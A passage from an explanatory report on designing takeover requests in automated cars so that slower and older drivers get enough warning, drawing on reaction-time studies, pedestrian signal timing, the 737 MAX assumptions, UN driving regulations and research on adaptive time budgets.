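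*Highway Geometry and Driver Performance* criticises road standards for relying on the driving population as a whole or on research biased towards younger drivers. Another criticism is that engineers use the same reaction time on every road. AASHTO partly accepts this, since it warns that 2.5 seconds is not enough for the most complex situations and prescribes a longer "decision sight distance" for them. A carmaker could likewise give drivers more time to react at a confusing junction than on an empty motorway.

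Savolainen and colleagues propose lowering the assumed reaction time to 2.2 seconds, the 90th percentile in the recorded crashes and near-crashes. The mean was 1.3 seconds. If slightly harder braking is also assumed, the stopping distance at 60 mph would fall from 566 to 522 feet. Better data justify revising the figure, but the change would remove a margin that has protected some drivers who react more slowly than the 90th percentile.

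It is uncertain how much that margin helped. On the freeways Savolainen and colleagues studied, there were 0.43 crashes per million vehicle miles where drivers could see 495 feet or less, and 0.21 where they could see about 645 feet. The rate did not improve further at longer distances. Roads with poor views may be dangerous for other reasons, and some of the distance categories covered only a mile or two of road. Still, the pattern fits the idea that making a design more generous eventually stops helping.

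### Walking speeds at pedestrian signals

Pedestrian signals pose nearly the same problem as takeovers. In both, a person gets a cue, takes a moment to start and must finish before a hazard arrives. Engineers calculate crossing time by dividing the width of the road by an assumed walking speed. For many years the American standard for that speed was 4 feet per second.

Stollof, McGee and Eccles (2007), in *Pedestrian Signal Safety for Older Persons*, observed people crossing at 24 junctions in six parts of the United States. They compared the standard walking speed of 4 feet per second with the 15th-percentile speed, which 85 per cent of people exceed and which is the usual basis for timing signals. In all six places, the standard was slow enough for younger people at that percentile but too fast for older people at the same percentile. It suited the average person over 65. In Wisconsin,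 Gates, Noyce and colleagues (2006) had found that fewer than half of people over 65 walked at least 4 feet per second.

An engineer who looked only at a percentile for all pedestrians would not have seen that a large share of older people needed more time. In a study published by the National Academies, the 15th-percentile walking speed was 3.77 feet per second for people up to 60 and 3.03 for older people. The combined figure was 3.70, almost the same as for the younger group, because only 106 of the 2,430 pedestrians were older.

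The current rules use several speeds. Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), California's version of the federal rules, sets a default of 3.5 feet per second. It asks engineers to consider 2.8 where older or disabled people routinely cross. These are the times for a road 70 feet wide:

| Assumed walking speed | Where the figure comes from | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 ft/s | Former American standard | 17.5 s |
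| 3.5 ft/s | Current default | 20.0 s |
| 3.0 ft/s | About the 15th percentile of older people | 23.3 s |
| 2.8 ft/s | California, where older or disabled people routinely cross | 25.0 s |
| 1.5 ft/s | Some people with impaired gait or stamina | 46.7 s |

The University of Iowa's *3.5.5 Crossing Times* (2020) gives the slowest walking speed, 1.5 feet per second "or less" for some people. Signals timed with any of the speeds engineers use leave these people in the road when the time runs out. Capping the assumed speed for older people as a group doesn't protect them either, so they need something else, such as a refuge in the middle of the road where they can wait for the next signal.

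The default of 3.5 works better for older people than the table suggests, because the walk signal normally lasts at least 7 seconds before the crossing time begins. Stollof and colleagues found that older people at the 15th percentile could finish crossing at every junction in their study if they left the kerb within 3 seconds. But according to the University of Iowa, older people, blind people and people with cognitive disabilities often wait until they are sure the traffic has stopped. So the people who most need the spare seconds are the most likely to use them up before they step off. Takeover budgets have the same weakness if the designer counts on slow drivers to start responding at once.

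Stollof and colleagues also used a traffic simulation to estimate how much the slower walking speeds would delay drivers. At junctions with plenty of spare capacity, even 3 feet per second added little delay. At junctions close to capacity, 3.5 feet per second caused a minor to moderate increase and 3 feet per second caused a major one. Longer signal cycles would also make pedestrians wait longer to cross. Because the delay varies so much between sites, a designer should measure it before rejecting a slower design. The same likely applies to human review, where an extra minute per case matters much more to a team with a backlog than to one with a short queue.

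Caltrans also allows engineers to assume a walking speed of up to 4 feet per second where people can get extra time by holding down the button. This spares everyone else the longer wait and doesn't require anyone to prove a disability. But a slow walker who doesn't know to hold down the button gets less time than under the default. Designers who offer more time on request should keep the basic allowance safe for people who never ask.

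### The assumed pilot on the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines select the people who oversee automation more strictly than almost any other employer, since pilots must train and hold a licence. A design can still fail if it depends on an untested assumption about pilots, as the 737 MAX did. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both, a faulty reading of the angle between the wing and the airflow set off MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

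*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls without "exceptional piloting skill or strength", act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with the regulator's guidance, but they included no percentile or failure rate, so nobody could check what share of pilots they described.

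Boeing put pilots in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, the surface on the tail that MCAS controlled. In flight, the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The problem was therefore easier to recognise in the simulator than in flight.

Three crews met the real problem and responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain switched off the electric control of the stabiliser, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew landed safely. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched off the electric control, but the aircraft was still badly out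 of balance, and the control appears from the flight data to have been on again shortly before the crash.

The NTSB did not find that the pilots who crashed were slower or less able than others, so the accidents are weak evidence about the least able pilots. They are better evidence that even a selected group varies, and that an unfamiliar emergency can reveal differences that don't show in routine work. The Daily Herald quoted Clint Balog, an expert on human performance in aviation, as saying that some pilots stay focused under almost any number of warnings. He thought better testing could account for the differences in skill and experience.

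The assumptions about pilots also led to weaker safeguards for cases when pilots failed to respond in time. Because Boeing expected them to do so, it rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which meant less strict safety requirements. The same could happen with an automated car or an AI system if its maker relies on human oversight to justify leaving out other protection.

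The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts set off by a failure affect pilots' responses, and reduce the harm when pilots don't respond as expected. It also asked the regulator to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about those responses. The regulator and the industry had identified the lack of such methods in a joint study in 2002. A designer who assumes without checking that "a trained operator will respond immediately" is assuming a takeover time of about zero for everyone.

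## Setting warnings, a time budget and a fallback

After deciding which drivers a car must serve, a designer chooses how early the car will alert them to take over, what signal it will use and what it will do if nobody responds. This last choice, the fallback, deserves the most care because it determines whether a late response ends in a crash or only in a stopped car.

### Where the published time budgets come from

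The fixed time budgets that researchers suggest run from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies as examples, and these five show the range:

| Budgets tested | Speed | Mean takeover times | Budget suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 8 s | 72 km/h | Not reported | 5 s |
| 4 and 7 s | 97 km/h | 1.75 and 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 5 and 7 s | 120 km/h | 2.10 and 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
| 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 s | Not reported | About 2 to 3 s | 10 s |
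| 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 60 km/h | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | 15 s |

In eight of the 11 studies, the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better without showing that 7 is enough. The range therefore reflects what researchers chose to test at least as much as what drivers need.

Seven seconds is the common time budget for distracted drivers, but there is good reason to doubt it. Liang and colleagues note that Gold and others found drivers poorly aware of the situation with a 7-second budget, and that Eriksson and Stanton thought it might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Tanshi and Söffker, however, found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h, though suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. A slower car needs less time to stop, so a time budget is hard to judge without knowing the speed.

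The longest preferred warning time is 45 seconds, which older people favoured over 15 seconds in a 2020 study by Yin and Pan. Their preference reflects how the handover felt, so it is weak evidence that 45 seconds is safer. A 45-second warning is also impractical for most hazards, because at 120 km/h the car would have to identify the problem 1.5 kilometres ahead. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but a load that has just fallen off a lorry will usually be out of sight at that distance.

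### Too little time and too much

A short budget leads to rough driving partly through simple arithmetic. A driver who stays in the lane and brakes steadily to stop just short of an obstacle needs a deceleration of

deceleration = speed ÷ (2 × takeover buffer)

In Gold and others' experiment at 120 km/h, the average driver had 2.9 seconds left with the 5-second budget and 4.1 seconds with the 7-second one. Stopping would have required braking at 5.7 m/s² in the first case and 4.1 m/s² in the second. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international rules for Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, classes automatic braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A slow driver who used 4 of the 5 seconds would need to brake at almost 17 m/s² to stop. Ordinary tyres can't deliver that, so the driver would have to swerve instead.

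Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time tend to overreact, especially those who are sensitive to risk. Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time*, found that drivers were less ready to take over and performed worse when the warning was short, when they were doing a demanding mental task, or when oncoming traffic was heavy.

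When drivers are given a longer time budget, most of the extra time remains as a buffer after they take over. In the study that compared 4 and 7 seconds, the average driver took over only 0.04 seconds later with the longer budget. Increasing the budget from 3 to 15 seconds delayed the average driver by one second. Liang and colleagues calculate that the suggested budgets leave an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

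A very early request can seem like a false alarm because the driver looks up and sees an empty road. After several such requests, a driver may reasonably learn to finish reading the page before responding. Lengthening the time budget to help slow drivers can therefore teach quick drivers to respond more slowly.

### Choosing the signal

A purely visual request is a poor choice, because a driver who is reading may not see it. Yoon and others (2019) tested seven combinations of signals on drivers who were making a phone call or watching a video. These are the mean takeover times in seconds, as Liang and colleagues reproduce them:

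| Signal | Phone call | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

People responded faster on average to any pair of signals than to any single signal, and a third signal brought no consistent further gain. Adding a second signal cut the mean response time by about 0.3 seconds and the standard deviation from about 1.24 to 0.95 seconds, so the gain at two standard deviations above the mean is nearly 0.9 seconds. This figure is rough because takeover times are skewed, but it suggests that slow responders benefit most.

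A second signal also protects people who miss the first. *From young to old* (Martinez and Huang, 2024) points out that music, conversation or road noise can drown out a sound. Suppose one driver in 20 misses a chime and one in 20 misses a vibrating seat. If the causes are unrelated, such as poor hearing and a thick coat, only one in 400 misses both. But a driver who is asleep may miss both for the same reason, so a designer can't assume the one-in-400 figure applies to everyone.

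### Explaining the request

Martinez and Huang tested what information the signal should give the driver. They compared ten people aged 65 to 76 with eleven aged 18 to 29. Some signals marked the surrounding vehicles, for example with a red square around an obstacle ahead, while others pointed to the safest lane with a green arrow. The comparison signal was a plain red circle. The signals came through a vibrating seat, either alone or together with the display.

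People understood the situation better and processed the information faster when the signals showed them where the obstacles were than when they showed an arrow, although the researchers had expected the arrow to work better. Adding the display to the vibration made processing faster but did not improve understanding. The older group processed the information more slowly than the younger group but understood the situation equally well. The experiment had 21 participants, all free of cognitive impairment, so it could easily have missed a difference in understanding. Earlier experiments with young adults also had mixed results for arrows. In one, arrows led to slightly faster takeovers than obstacle signals did. In another, vibrations that pointed to the safe side made responses slower and rougher than a plain signal did.

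Another reason to show the obstacle rather than an arrow is that the arrow is advice from a system that has just reached its limit. Confused drivers are the most likely to follow that advice without looking.

Explaining why a takeover is needed also seems to help. In a simulator experiment with 39 older and 37 younger drivers, researchers tested three interfaces based on older drivers' requirements. The best one told drivers the state of the vehicle and why they had to take over, which led to better takeovers and a lower workload. A reason such as "roadworks in 500 metres" could also deal with the false alarm problem, because the driver no longer has to see the hazard to believe in it.

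A takeover request can also come in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this with 32 people in a simulator as they approached a motorway exit. Some requests were a single command, while others gave information, then a warning, then the command. With staged requests, drivers looked at the road and took over faster, trusted the system more and reported less mental workload. Drivers who waited for the command before responding were among those who gained most, which makes staging attractive when designing for the slowest responders. However, splitting 32 people by how they responded leaves small groups. The exit was also known well in advance, whereas a sudden obstacle would leave no time for the earlier stages.

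### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that separate opposing traffic and prohibit pedestrians and cyclists. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does nothing, the normal sequence is as follows:

| Time since the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears with a sound, a vibration or both. The car keeps driving, and its own screens stop showing films or other entertainment. |
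| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes more insistent and includes vibration. |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights. |
| Standstill | The system switches off. The car will not move again without the driver. |

The ten seconds are the minimum wait before the car may begin to stop because the driver has not responded. Some summaries of the regulation wrongly present them as time the driver is sure to have, but after a severe failure of the car or the system, the car may begin to stop at once. The ten seconds also differ from a time budget in the experimental sense, because the automation must keep controlling the car after they run out.

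The usual hazard in simulator experiments is a blocked lane, and the regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind the obstruction by itself at any speed it is allowed to drive. If a reader takes 12 seconds to respond, the car should therefore stop rather than crash.

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. The regulation tells carmakers to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. If the car holds its speed *v* for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate, the distance it needs is

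10 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 4)

At 120 km/h this comes to about 470 metres and 18 seconds from request to standstill. For an unexpected event, the car issues the request when it detects the problem, so the time available depends on the range of its sensors.

The car also has to check that the driver is available to respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Within every 30 seconds, it must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't, it warns the driver immediately and must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. If a driver passes out just after a check, the car could therefore take up to 45 seconds to issue the request and at least another ten to start stopping. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 kilometres in that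 time.

These checks show whether a driver is awake and in the seat, but not whether the driver reacts quickly, and someone with early dementia could pass all of them. The rule about screens covers only the car's own displays, so a driver can still read a phone or a paperback. Holding a device delays the average takeover by more than a second.

To end the request once it has begun, the driver must steer, brake or accelerate while holding the wheel, or hold the wheel while the car confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Requiring more than a hand on the wheel is a sensible protection for slow drivers, who may grab it well before they understand what is ahead. But steering firmly enough also ends the automation, so a startled driver can still take over too soon.

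Few Europeans will encounter this sequence for now, since BMW and Mercedes have both pulled back from Level 3. The original regulation allowed such systems only up to 60 km/h. Under the current text, a faster system must be able to change lanes by itself during the minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach a hard shoulder. This makes high-speed Level 3 systems harder to build but their fallback much better.

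### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, in which the driver remains responsible throughout, so there is no takeover buffer to design. The car monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver stops paying attention, the car gives warnings and eventually stops.

The stop resembles the one in Regulation 157 but protects against a different failure. A Level 2 car stops because the driver has ignored its warnings. If the driver is looking ahead and the car misreads the road, it may give no warning. The regulation accepts that such a system may fail to recognise some conditions. UNECE also acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere, and that drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely as it improves.

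These rules have since become more permissive. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European road safety group ETSC, reports that delegates endorsed changes in January that let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation. On motorways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel while it does so. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, ETSC objects that regulators accept weaker performance from Level 2 systems because a human is supervising, even though people are bad at supervising for long. This objection is strong because the slowest and least attentive drivers get the least protection from the systems that most people will buy.

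### The new global rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in general, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The first of the two sets of rules is a global technical regulation, which each country must bring into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that can't do so has to explain why. The second, Regulation 185, leads to approvals that other participating countries recognise. It was not yet in force in early December, because the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

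The new rules contain fewer fixed tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show, with a documented safety case, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also show that the system manages the transition to manual control. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from a vehicle security company, adds that a system relying on a "fallback user" must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If they don't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

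The definition of readiness is still fairly loose. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would check whether the user has looked at the areas relevant to driving, including the windscreen, windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, a look at just one of them could be enough. This check would detect a driver who is still reading, but not one who has looked up without understanding what is happening.

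Some countries will go further than the shared text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and stronger rules on training users. The Council of the EU listed amendments to UN Regulations 157 and 171 for the June meeting, so a designer should check the latest versions before relying on any time limit they give in seconds.

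### How much a safe stop helps slow drivers

Suppose a share *p* of drivers respond too late, and the car then stops safely with probability *s*. The chance that a takeover fails completely is

p × (1 − s)

On the earlier estimate, 8.1 per cent of older drivers who have been reading would miss a 7-second budget. If the car then stopped safely 99 times out of 100, only about 0.08 per cent of their takeovers would fail completely. Without a fallback, the designer would need a budget of about 13.4 seconds to get the same result. A good fallback can therefore help slow drivers more than several extra seconds would, without interrupting other drivers' reading.

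The fallback doesn't make the arrangement equal, though. It divides everyone's risk by 100, so older drivers in this example still face about 90 times the risk of younger ones. Even with the ten seconds in Regulation 157, the car would also start to stop in about nine of every 1,000 takeovers by older readers, and in almost none by younger readers. Each stop may leave a flustered person on a motorway, who then has to pull away into fast traffic.

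The calculation also assumes that the fallback works equally well whether the driver is quick or slow, which may not be true. Heavy rain or confusing roadworks can delay the driver and impair the sensors at the same time, so a success rate from dry test tracks would be far too optimistic. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes judging a car by its own fallback instead of the driver's reactions, accepts a success rate as evidence only if the manufacturer declares the conditions under which it was measured. It also asks manufacturers to record where the car stopped and how long it took to detect the fault, begin the fallback and reach a safe state. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fallback works at least 99 per cent of the time, a manufacturer needs about 300 successful stops in a row under each set of conditions.

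If the car can reliably reach a hard shoulder or lay-by, a time budget long enough for 99 per cent of drivers in each group is reasonable, because the fallback can cover the rest. If the car can only stop in its own lane, a stop is a partial failure because another driver may hit the car from behind. The designer should then lengthen the budget until such stops are rare in every group, or limit the system to slow traffic.

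### Where stopping isn't safe

Some stretches of road, such as tunnels and narrow bridges without a shoulder, have nowhere good to stop. The map shows these places, so the car can ask the driver to take over before it enters one, and stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that all systems should aim to stop in a safe location when they leave the conditions they were built for, whether or not a human is there to take over. A car that cannot do this should not offer automated driving on the approach to a place with nowhere good to stop.

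Sudden failures are harder to handle because the fallback loses equipment it needs if a tyre bursts or the brakes fail. Under Regulation 157, the system is then allowed to fall short of its requirements and must only aim for a safe handover. A slow driver may get almost no useful warning. Duplicate brakes and steering would help more than a louder alarm, because even a quick driver can do little with a car that won't respond. A fallback also doesn't help when the system doesn't detect its own error, because nothing triggers the takeover request or the stop.

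Outside driving, there is often no equivalent of stopping on the hard shoulder. An aircraft can't stop while its pilots work out which warning matters, a problem the 737 MAX crews faced. A benefits office can hold a doubtful claim until somebody checks it, but the claimant may go without money in the meantime. A hospital can't leave a scan that may show bleeding in the brain until after the weekend, so it needs a second person on duty who can read it if the first is too slow.

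## Adapting the handover to the person and the moment

A fixed time budget gives the same notice to a driver watching the road and to one absorbed in a novel. If the car could detect the difference, it could alert the distracted driver earlier and the attentive one later. Liang and colleagues recommend this kind of adaptive budget in their review, but the evidence is still thin, and much of it comes from one simulator at Delft University of Technology.

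### The rule and the experiment behind it

The car first predicts how long this driver would need to take over at this moment. It then adds a takeover buffer, which leaves time for the manoeuvre and absorbs some of the error in the prediction:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car alerts the driver to take over when the time left before it reaches its limit falls to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. For example, if a car travelling at 100 km/h predicts a takeover time of 3 seconds and adds a buffer of 6 seconds, it alerts the driver 9 seconds, or 250 metres, before the end of the stretch where it can drive itself.

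In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 to find out how long the buffer should be. Each driver took over in nine scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three levels of a memory task. The request always came 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision in its lane. After each takeover, drivers rated how satisfied they were with their performance and how much they had worried about an accident. They also used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

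Every driver had 7 seconds to take over, and nobody crashed. Drivers who took over within 1 to 2 seconds, leaving a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, did best. They were the most satisfied and the least worried, and they braked and steered more gently than drivers with short buffers. However, the researchers never varied the buffer directly, so these drivers may have done well because they were quick or the scene was easy, rather than because they had time to spare.

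The experiment also can't confirm Liang and colleagues' suggestion that longer buffers stop helping, because no buffer could be longer than 7 seconds. They cite a 2021 experiment in which other researchers offered drivers buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and drivers liked the 4-second buffer best.

The Delft rule for choosing a buffer comes from the slider. Drivers who had taken over in 1 to 2 seconds wanted a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, while those who had taken 3 to 7 seconds wanted 5.30. Liang and colleagues think the quickest drivers had rushed or overreacted and therefore wanted more time. Their rule adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. They also fitted a straight line to the drivers' answers:

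preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

The two methods give these budgets:

| Predicted takeover time | Buffer under the rule | Time budget under the rule | Time budget from the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 6.35 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 2.9 s | 6.35 s | 9.25 s | 8.63 s |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s | 8.81 s |
| 4.5 s | 5.30 s | 9.80 s | 10.01 s |

Under the rule, a driver with a prediction of 3.1 seconds gets 0.85 seconds less than one with a prediction of 2.9, even though the first driver is probably slower. Anyone with a prediction between 3 and 4.05 seconds gets less time than someone at exactly 3. The straight line avoids this drop, so it is the better starting point for a designer.

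The threshold for the drop is also uncertain. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, puts it at 3 seconds in one chapter and 2 seconds in the conclusion. With the 2-second threshold, the driver with a prediction of 2.9 seconds would get 8.20 seconds instead of 9.25.

Liang and colleagues report that the rule's average error in matching drivers' preferred time budgets was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. This is a weak test, because the preferences came from the same drivers whose answers had produced the rule. Drivers also generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and the rule gives more than 7 in every row of the table, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done about as well. Most importantly, no participant experienced an adaptive budget. They said how much time they would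 have liked, which may differ from the amount that would have improved their driving.

### Profile or current state

A car could predict takeover time from the driver's general characteristics, such as age and experience, or from the driver's state at that moment. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, compared the two approaches using 479 takeovers from the Delft experiment. They used 13 general characteristics, including age, gender, distance driven, trust in automation and whether the driver's style was anxious, angry, patient or reckless. They measured state as *perceived spare capacity*, which is how capable the driver felt during the takeover minus how demanding it seemed.

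| Information used | Variation in takeover time explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 characteristics | 1% | 1.00 s |
| Perceived spare capacity | 13% | 0.94 s |
| Both | 14% | 0.94 s |

Once the model of takeover time included drivers' spare capacity, adding the 13 driver characteristics made no significant difference. The characteristics may still affect takeover time through the driver's state. They explained 20 per cent of the variation in spare capacity, and 39 per cent when combined with the traffic and the memory task. Drivers with an anxious style tended to feel they had less spare capacity.

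However, a car could not use this measure of spare capacity, because drivers reported it in a survey after each takeover. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret, since a driver who has just handled a takeover badly may report low capacity for that reason.

Even with this advantage, the predictions were poor. For individual takeovers, the correlation between predicted and actual times was only about 0.4. Liang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and takeover time, but that figure uses the average takeover time at each level of spare capacity.

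A well-calibrated model that explains only 14 per cent of the variation in takeover times would give most drivers nearly the same time budget, including many of the slow ones for whom the designer wanted to adapt it. Actual takeover times had a standard deviation of about 1.3 seconds, but the model's predictions would have a standard deviation of only about half a second (1.3 × √0.14).

### What a car can sense before the request

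Liang and colleagues compare the information a car could use instead of a survey, and rate how consistently researchers have found that it predicts takeover time:

| Information | Typical source | Validation | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving context | Radar, lidar, GPS | Wide | Describes the road, not the driver |
| Readiness of hands and feet | Steering and pedal sensors | Wide | Says little about attention |
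| Driver profile | Questionnaires, past records | Moderate | Misses momentary changes |
| Gaze | Cameras in the cabin | Emerging | Poor light or a blocked view |
| Mental state | Wearable sensors, such as heart-rate trackers | Emerging | Noise and body movement |

The paper's text rates gaze more highly than this ranking does, describing visual attention as a consistently validated signal that is ready to use. The best-validated signals are also of limited use in conditional automation. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can identify a driver who is already in position, but they can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is half asleep if both have their hands in their laps.

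Kim and Jo (2026), in *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, tried to predict slow takeovers using only information available before the request. Participants in a simulator texted, drank water or watched the traffic. The researchers also recorded where people looked, their age and experience, and their answers to a questionnaire about driving habits. They counted a takeover as slow if the driver took more than 4 seconds to press the button for manual driving. They took this limit from UN Regulation 157, where it is the latest time for a stronger warning, not a deadline for the driver.

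Their best model used ten pieces of information, while another used only the driver's task. The published rates imply these results for 78 takeovers, of which 25 were slow:

| Method | Slow takeovers caught | Quick takeovers wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 17 of 25 | 10 of 53 | 77% |
| Driver's task only | 23 of 25 | 28 of 53 | 62% |
| Assume everyone is quick | 0 of 25 | 0 of 53 | 68% |

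Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between these methods, because assuming that everyone is quick is more accurate than the model that uses only the task. A wrong flag may interrupt the driver's texting for a few seconds, while a missed slow takeover could end in a crash. On that basis, the task-only model is better, although it does little more than allow extra time for anyone who isn't watching the road. The 77 per cent is probably an overestimate, since Kim and Jo tried 21 sets of information and chose the one that gave the best result.

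Designers also need to predict how well people drive after taking over, not just how quickly they do it. *From prediction to prevention* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 drivers on simulated expressway ramps. Aggressive drivers took over faster than cautious ones but were less stable afterwards. A straight-line rule would give the aggressive drivers less time, although they might need more to steady the car. In the Delft data, Liang found that awareness of the situation mainly predicted fast reflexes, such as getting hands back on the wheel, while spare capacity mattered more for how well people drove. Detecting a driver's glance at the road with a camera may therefore help predict a quick grab of the wheel more than a good takeover.

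### People the model has not seen

Predictions are likely to be least accurate for the people who most need accurate ones. Kim and Jo's study had no participants over 53. It recruited 46 people but lost 15 because the eye tracking failed and another five for other reasons. The Delft experiment included people up to age 72, but only those who could drive without glasses, which rules out many older drivers. Liang's thesis lists older drivers, novices and people with cognitive impairments among the groups researchers still need to test such models on.

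Some people also take far longer than any of these models predict. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. If a model predicts 3.1 seconds and the driver takes 9, the Delft rule's budget of 8.4 seconds runs out before the driver takes control.

A cautious default limits the harm when the car cannot reliably estimate how much warning a driver needs. If the camera cannot find the driver's eyes, or the driver is unlike anyone in the training data, the car should allow enough time for a slow driver. An average warning time would be too short for the slower drivers in this group.

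### When the driver or the budget changes

A correct prediction can quickly go out of date. For example, a driver is watching the road as the car approaches the end of its automated stretch. The model predicts 2 seconds, so the car is set to issue the request 8.35 seconds before the end. With 9 seconds left, the driver picks up a book. The prediction rises to 4.5 seconds and the budget to 9.8 seconds, so the request is already 0.8 seconds late. The car can't recover that time, which is a good reason not to cut the budget just because a driver is currently attentive.

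A time budget that keeps changing may also confuse people. A driver who gets 10 seconds' notice at a motorway exit on Monday and 8 on Tuesday can't learn how long they have to finish what they're doing. Liang and colleagues argue in their review that carmakers should present time budgets to drivers as uncertain estimates. Such estimates are honest, but a driver who has just looked up from an email will get more use from a countdown or the distance to the exit.

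Letting the car learn from experience creates another difficulty. One proposed system would store each takeover and use similar past ones to set the next time budget. But people tend to take longer when they have more time, so a slow takeover could lead to a longer budget, which then produces a slower takeover. For most drivers this would settle quickly, because a longer budget delays them only slightly. However, some drivers use all the time available, and their budget could keep growing, so the designer needs to cap it.

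### Privacy and age

The information that would improve predictions is often the most personal. A camera trained on someone's face all day, or a record of their heart rate, could reveal much more about their life than a pedal sensor. According to Liang's thesis, researchers have yet to develop monitoring that is unobtrusive and protects privacy. A carmaker could reduce the risk by processing the images inside the car and keeping only the result, such as "holding a phone".

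After a crash, however, there would be reasons to keep more data. Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes over takeovers to rely heavily on the car's data recorder. The record could help the manufacturer if it shows that the driver ignored ample warning, or help the driver if it shows that the car predicted a slow takeover and still gave too little time. Carmakers should therefore decide what the car will record, and who may see the data, before they sell the system.

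On the earlier estimate, giving younger drivers who are reading 5.6 seconds of warning and older ones 9.9 would hold both groups to the same failure limit without calling the younger ones back early. But setting the warning by age would shorten it for young people who are slow, including some novices, and give older drivers who are watching the road extra time that, on average, they don't need.

Kim and Jo's results only weakly support using age to adapt the handover. Drivers averaged 39 years old in slow takeovers and 34 in quick ones. The researchers call 44 the most critical age, but they chose it by testing a split at every year of age and taking the one with the lowest p-value. That method will produce a "critical" age even if nothing changes at that age.

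The effect on older people also depends on what the car does with its prediction. Extra notice is a minor inconvenience. Kim and Jo suggest that when a driver is likely to be slow, the car could also prompt them to stop what they are doing and look at the road. An alert 70-year-old might then be interrupted repeatedly, mainly because of their age. Designers who do use age should use it only to give drivers more notice.

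### Emergencies

The car can adapt a handover only when there is time to spare. If it first detects a fallen load 6 seconds ahead, it can give any driver at most 6 seconds, whatever the model predicts. Liang and colleagues say their framework is mainly for situations that are not time-critical, and that in an emergency the car should immediately issue the request or act by itself.

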